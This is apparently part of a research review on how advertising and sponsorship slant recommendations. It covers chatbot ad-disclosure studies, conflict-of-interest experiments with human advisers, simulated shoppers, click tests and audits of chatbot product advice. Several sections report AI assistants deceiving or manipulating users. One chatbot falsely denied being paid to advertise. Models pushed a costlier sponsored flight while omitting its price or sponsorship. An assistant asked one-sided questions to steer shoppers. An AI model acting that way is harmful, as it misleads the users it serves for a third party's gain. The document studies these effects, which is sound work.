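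Salvi and colleagues also suggest that trust built in conversation may be "uniquely fragile", because the drop was significant in every chat group but not in the search group. The fairest comparison is between search and chat placement, since neither involved a sales pitch. The drops in these two groups differ by 2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3, so the evidence that trust is more fragile in chat is weak.

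### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, did ask people about the label. They built a chatbot that worked products into its answers and gave 179 people tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. They told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. About a third used a version without advertising, a third saw unlabelled advertising, and a third saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained advertising. Clicking the link opened a list of the advertised products and the reason for showing them.

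In the groups with the link, 27 people noticed it, 4 clicked on it, and 29 did neither. Tang and colleagues state in their introduction that 49.15% of participants "did not notice any ads" even with the disclosure. That percentage matches 29 people out of 59, so it seems to be the share who missed the link, not the share who missed the advertising. In the groups with advertising, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands in the answers, though fewer recognised them as advertisements. One person saw two online course providers in the answers and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

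The "Sponsored" link did seem to affect trust. Among people who used the GPT-4o version, those who had the link rated the chatbot lower on every quality in the questionnaire than those who saw unlabelled advertising. The unlabelled version scored higher on credibility and helpfulness than the one without advertising, perhaps because some people mistook the product links for references. If only half of the people noticed the "Sponsored" link, its effect on them may be about twice the average effect.

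These comparisons have only about 30 people per group, because Tang and colleagues also split participants between two language models. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, points out that the small sample makes the null findings less convincing, and asks whether sponsored search results would produce the same reactions. Much of the anger at the advertising came only after the survey began asking about it, so that anger wasn't a reaction to the link alone.

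About 18 people asked the chatbot itself about the advertising, far more than clicked on the link. One complained that the chatbot had at first denied being paid to advertise. A label can do little for users who ask the chatbot what it means and get a false answer.

Tang and colleagues measured whether people noticed the label and how much they trusted the chatbot. The study didn't ask people to choose a product, so it can't show whether those who lost trust also discounted the recommendations. The e-book experiment recorded choices but not whether people noticed or believed the labels.

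### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Earlier research studied the same problem with human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser. According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, the 147 students worked through six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates.

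The jars held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type below the advice disclosed the conflict to the estimator.

| Advisers' pay | Average advice | Compared with the true value | Compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
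| For accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | −$1.68 | Within $1 |
| For high estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | +$2.00 | +$3.32 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | +$6.00 | More than +$7 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, so estimators needed to discount it more. Suppose an estimator reads the disclosure note and subtracts $3 from the average advice of $24.16. Her estimate is still $3 too high, whereas it would have been only $2 too high if she had copied the advice given without disclosure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators discounted too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. They earned less with disclosure than without it, and their advisers earned more.

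Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for both, although some advisers in that research became more restrained after disclosure.

The e-book assistants did not react this way. Their descriptions of promoted books were longer than those of competing books by 64 words with disclosure and 67 words without it, and their techniques were nearly the same in both cases. But they were instructed to persuade strongly either way, so they had no restraint for disclosure to remove. A company that had to label its promotions could still respond as the human advisers did, by instructing its assistant to persuade more aggressively.

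Warnings may fail even when the advice stays the same. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect. But each combination of the four kinds of warning and two kinds of suggestion had only about 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

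Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2012) note in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people may also discount advice too heavily, and that how much they discount it varies widely.

### Trusting the advice less and following it more

Loewenstein and colleagues then describe experiments in which disclosure changed trust and choices in opposite directions. Participants chose between two die rolls for prizes. Roll A had more than twice the expected value of roll B, and about 92% of people in a pilot preferred it. Some advisers got a die roll of their own only if the person they advised picked B.

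Among people whose adviser recommended B, the non-preferred option, 52% picked it when they didn't know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and 81% picked it when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Those who knew trusted the advice less, so measuring trust alone would have made the disclosure look effective. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

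The pressure to follow the advice seems to depend on the adviser knowing that the other person knows about the conflict. People followed the bad advice less often when an outside source told them about the conflict without the adviser knowing, when they chose in private, or when they had time to think before choosing. A shopper probably worries less about insulting a chatbot than about insulting a doctor. In the e-book experiment, disclosure didn't raise picks of promoted books. The effect may matter more when a salesperson is in the room.

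### Feedback, penalties and second opinions

Disclosure had better results in later experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced the bias in advice when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised got feedback. Church and Kuang found that it helped when people could penalise bad advisers, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

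Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to recognise. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was false, and feedback often exposed it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, once a person chose to use penalties, the system punished every liar automatically. In practice, a doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it, and a patient who gets no better can't tell whether bias was the reason.

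Cain helped run the original experiments, so he isn't a neutral judge of the replies, but the objection applies to book shopping too. A reader disappointed by a promoted novel never learns whether she would have enjoyed one of the other four more. But an assistant differs from a doctor in that its motive may be written down, as it was in the instruction to "strongly nudge" people toward sponsored books. An auditor who could read that instruction would not need to guess at what the assistant believed, but the shopper still would.

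In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report another coin-jar experiment and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

A second opinion can help people discount biased advice by the right amount, because it gives them something to compare it with. In the 2011 research, people who got a single piece of biased advice took it almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict of interest. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the second opinion helped only when people saw both pieces of advice together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the biased advice was clearly slanted.

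A bookshop could meet most of these conditions by showing a neutral summary beside the assistant's pitch for each book and labelling both. To test this, researchers could show one group the pitch with a "Sponsored" label and another group the same labelled pitch with the summary beside it. If the summary helped, the share choosing a promoted book should fall from about 55% toward 20%.

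## Simulated users, click tests and audits of live services

The experiments on films, books and advisers recorded what people chose from options that the researchers controlled. Three other kinds of evidence each lack part of this design. Simulations use language models in place of people. Click tests involve real users of live services, but nobody knows which item each user would have preferred. Audits record what chatbots recommend, but not what people then buy.

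### "Close to 50% of users"

In *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that close to 50% of simulated users changed their choices in response to biased explanations. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, simulated all of the users.

The researchers had trained the explaining models to favour one item in each product category: a shampoo, a doll or a bike. For each simulated user, they took a real Amazon customer's purchase history and held back the last purchase. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the rest of the history, along with explanations for the held-back product and the promoted item, and had it pick one of the two. It picked the promoted item in 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the category and the explaining model, so "close to 50%" is the top of the range.

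The word "changed" is a bigger problem, because each simulated user chose only once. Chen and colleagues count every pick of the promoted item as a change, which assumes that GPT-3.5-turbo would otherwise have picked the real purchase. They don't report how often it picked the real purchase when neither explanation was slanted. Predicting what someone will buy next is hard, and choosing between two products at random would select the promoted one 50% of the time. The slant did almost nothing if GPT-3.5-turbo would have picked the promoted item in 45% of cases anyway, but it did a lot if that figure would have been 5%.

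A second test did compare explanations from ordinary and biased models. GPT-3.5-turbo ranked ten products, one of them promoted, by how persuasive their explanations were. The promoted product scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so random ranking would average 0.29. Its average score was between 0.22 and 0.32 when ordinary models wrote the explanations, and between 0.82 and 0.92 when biased models did. The effect is very large, but GPT-3.5-turbo was ranking explanations rather than choosing a product.

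Humans took part only to check such judgements. Chen and colleagues had ten volunteers rate the persuasiveness of explanations on a three-point scale, then compared these ratings with those of six language models. GPT-3.5-turbo came closest. When it gave an explanation a particular rating, the volunteers agreed 73% of the time, averaged over the three ratings. But it correctly identified only 50% of the explanations the volunteers had placed at each rating, again on average. A model that gave every explanation the same rating would average 33% on this second measure. The volunteers never chose between products, so their ratings can't validate the simulated choices.

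### How well newer models stand in for people

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared 14 newer models with 216 people. Both rated explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 5 on six statements, including whether the text convinced them to watch the film. A language model had written the explanations from different amounts of information:

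| What the writing model received besides the film's title | Average rating by people | Average rating by models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to write for a lay reader and make the system transparent | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same instructions and the user's viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Viewing history and an instruction to write for a lay reader | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
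| The recommender's actual route to the film | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People and models agreed that the worst explanations were those that reported how the system had really found the film. The explanations people liked most were written without any information about the user or the system, so the connection between the two had to be made up. Neither people nor models reliably noticed such inventions, so a simulated user is no better than a person at catching a false explanation.

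Grok 4.1 Fast matched the human ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.41. If there were no ties, it would have put about 70 in every 100 pairs of explanations in the same order as people did, compared with 50 by guessing. Larger models generally did better than small ones. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using models to narrow down a long list of explanations before testing the best ones on people, which seems sensible given this level of agreement.

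Models also agreed with each other much more than people did. For the texts about the recommender's actual route that the models rated most alike, ratings had a standard deviation of 0.55 points across models and 1.26 across people. A slant's effect on choices depends on how much people's tastes vary. Nearly identical simulated shoppers may all switch to the promoted item, or none may, while a real crowd would split.

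The kind of explanation affected how the models rated the recommended films. With the same films and viewing histories, DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11. Slanted text could plausibly change a model's pick too, but the study compared only ratings. In the coffee and hotel experiment, people found two texts about equally helpful, although one led many more of them to pick a greener product. A model could therefore match human ratings perfectly and still predict people's picks poorly.

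### Shoppers with preferences set in advance

Simulation has one advantage over experiments on people, because the researcher can decide exactly what each shopper wants. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* uses this to measure harm. Each simulated shopper had fixed weights for three product features, so the better of two products was known. An assistant asked the shopper one question, and a separate recommender, which wasn't told which product was sponsored, chose one based on the answer.

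Two headphone models in the study show how a question can mislead. Model A was strong on one feature and model B on comfort, and their battery lives were equal. The assistant asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more. A shopper who cared most about model A's strong feature and one who cared most about comfort both truthfully answered "comfort", so nobody reading the conversations could have told them apart. The recommender chose model B for both, which was right only for the second shopper.

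When the assistant was told to ask such one-sided questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 70% of the 40 cases, up from 40%. Twelve shoppers got a worse product than they would have after a neutral question, and none got a better one. A milder instruction to stay helpful, which also mentioned the platform's commercial interest, changed no choices. The recommender made every final choice, and a human shopper who saw the specifications of both headphones might have overruled it.

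### Clicks on a shopping site

Live services can test explanations on many real people. In 2014, Zhang and colleagues proposed a recommender that uses reviews to work out which product features a customer cares about. According to the 2018 survey *Explainable Recommendation*, the recommender's explanations tell shoppers that they are interested in a particular feature and that the product does well on it.

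Zhang's dissertation, also titled *Explainable Recommendation* (2017), reports a test on people browsing electronics at JD.com, a Chinese online shop. A browser plug-in, not the shop itself, made the recommendations. Shoppers were randomly split into three groups, and the text appeared only when they held the mouse over a product. The analysis covers 944 products that all three groups saw:

| Explanation | Times a shopper hovered | Clicks | Click rate |
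|---|---|---|---|
| Feature sentence and word cloud | 15,933 | 691 | 4.34% |
| "Others also viewed" | 11,483 | 370 | 3.22% |
| None | 17,265 | 552 | 3.20% |

The feature explanations raised the click rate by 1.1 percentage points over no explanation, a relative increase of about 36%. The reported p-value of 0.041 implies a margin of error almost as large as the increase itself. The line about other shoppers made no visible difference. Shoppers who got the feature explanations also saw a word cloud of what reviewers had praised and criticised, so the test can't separate the effect of the sentence from that of the word cloud.

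Counting only products that shoppers hovered over makes sense, because text that nobody opens can't persuade anyone. But it may make the groups less comparable, because shoppers who learn that hovering brings up useful information may hover more often, and over different products, than shoppers who get nothing.

A second test is closer to the film experiment's critical texts. The plug-in also had a panel with a verdict on the product the shopper was already viewing. One group could read reasons for or against buying it, and the other got no reasons. The table shows how often shoppers put the product in their cart:

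| Verdict on the product | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.07% | 3.85% |
| Not recommended | 2.48% | 16.44% |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the reasons against a product put off 85% of the shoppers who would otherwise have added it to their cart, compared with about 12% for criticism of a film.

These results call for caution, though, because shoppers who saw no reasons added products the system advised against four times as often as products it recommended. Perhaps the system was poor at judging what they wanted, or people who hovered over the panel for an unrecommended product were already close to buying it. In that case, a small difference between the groups in who hovered could greatly affect the result. The 541 additions behind the 16.44% also came from only 733 shoppers, and a few keen buyers may account for many of them.

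The plug-in couldn't record whether anyone paid, so Zhang used what shoppers put in their carts as a substitute for what they bought. A shopper who left a camera out of her cart may have bought a better one, a worse one or none at all.

### Streams on a music service

*Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) studies the home page of Spotify, a music streaming service. The page arranges items in rows, each with a heading that explains why the listener is seeing them. The paper's system, Bart, learns which combinations of item and explanation lead people to stream something.

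Learning this from a few responses is unreliable. McInerney and colleagues give the example of two items that each have a 10% chance of a click. After ten showings of each, their observed click rates will match only 31.3% of the time. A system that then always showed the item with the higher rate might never collect enough data to show that the other was just as good.

The remedy is to show some items at random. Under one standard rule, a system with *n* candidates shows the one with the best prediction with probability 1 − ε + ε/*n*, and each of the others with probability ε/*n*. With ten candidates and ε = 0.1, these are 91% and 1%. Researchers can then estimate how listeners would respond if every item had an equal chance of being shown, by giving a response to one of the rarely shown items 91 times the weight of a response to the top item.

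Random variation of this kind could also isolate the effect of an explanation if the service showed the same album under different headings in the same place on the page. The test would still measure whether people streamed the album, and McInerney and colleagues ask whether the reward that Bart maximises approximates user satisfaction. *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, a Spotify patent covering the system, largely equates the two, listing click-through rate and the probability of consumption as examples of satisfaction.

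### What a click leaves out

Suppose the film service recommends the ghost story with an added line about a shocking twist. The traveller clicks, reads the plot summary, then goes back and watches the courtroom drama. A click test would count the line as a success, although it didn't change her choice. The result would be the same if she had watched the ghost story and hated it.

A click doesn't show which film a user prefers, because she can click on all three recommended films and watch only one, or click on one because she doubts the explanation given for it. It doesn't show regret either, because she clicks before she has watched anything. A stream or a full cart is better evidence of interest, but neither shows what she would have chosen with a neutral explanation, or whether she was glad of her choice.

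Clicking also takes almost no money or effort, and the most persuasive explanation can depend on how much expense or emotional strain comes with accepting a recommendation. *Paper Session 1*, from the 2018 ACM RecSys conference programme, summarises an experiment with 287 people on simulated and real dating platforms. Standard explanations considered only the person receiving the recommendation, while "reciprocal" ones considered both people. The reciprocal explanations worked better when accepting a match involved significant expense or emotional strain, and worse when it involved little of either. A shop that chose its explanations by counting clicks could therefore choose the less persuasive text for expensive purchases.

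An operator could learn more by randomly assigning explanations and tracking everyone who saw them, including those who didn't click. For a shop, the useful outcomes would be purchases and returns. For a music service, they might include whether people played the recommended album again a month later.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

Audits and model tests examine the advice itself. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but didn't require, prioritizing airlines that paid the booking company a commission. A scripted customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model could offer a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

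Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. These models all date from 2025, so their successors may behave differently. On average, the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poorer.

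Rewording the suggestion made no detectable difference. Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest often lowered the rate, but raised it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini in nearly every case, sometimes to above 90%. An operator who wants to protect customers may therefore not be able to rely on such an instruction.

In another test, the customer asked to book a specific flight that had no sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted its price 21% of the time on average and the fact that it was sponsored 65% of the time. The assistants in the e-book experiment also rarely made false claims, and the film experiment's slanted texts worked entirely by leaving out points on one side.

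No traveller read any of this advice. How many people would overpay depends on how often the assistant recommends the more expensive flight and how many customers follow the recommendation. If it recommends that flight to 50 of 100 customers and 40% of those 50 follow the advice, 20 people overpay. If the price puts off nearly everyone and only 4% follow it, two overpay. Wu and colleagues measured only how often the assistant recommends the more expensive flight. The e-book study found strong persuasion, but a promoted book cost the reader nothing extra, so its results can't simply be used to estimate how many customers would follow the advice.

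### Product advice from live chatbots

Wu and colleagues wrote the commercial instructions themselves, but outsiders studying a live service can see only its answers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions that real users had typed into chatbots and put every question three times to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. They submitted the questions from the Netherlands without logging in. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, appeared in usable form in 134 of 351 searches.

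| Among answers that named a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap in products when the question was repeated | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The overlap is the number of products that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five products with two in common have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. The true overlaps are somewhat higher than the table shows, because the count treats "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

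A phrase such as "my pick" tilts an answer toward one product, but it isn't evidence that anyone paid for the tilt. ChatGPT's phone recommendations differed about as much from one attempt to the next as they did from those in AI Overviews, whereas a phone it was promoting should have kept coming up. This doesn't rule out paid influence, because a service could rotate between several sponsors and the audit didn't test whether companies that advertise got more recommendations.

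The audit also can't show whether people are more likely to buy a product that a chatbot calls its pick. Researchers could test this by taking saved answers, attaching "my pick" to one of the listed products at random, and letting people choose. If the phrase had no effect, people would choose each product as often with it as without it.

Such an experiment should use answers from the public chatbot. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put questions to the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, then moments later sent the same questions to the developer versions. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT had only 12% of their cited websites in common, and the two versions of Gemini had 15%. An assistant that researchers build on a developer version may therefore give different advice from the one shoppers use.

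Outsiders may soon see more than ChatGPT's answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission decided at the end of August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine under EU law. Its provider must therefore undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. If that access covers both the commercial instructions behind an answer and what users did next, researchers could study both the slant people were shown and how it affected them.
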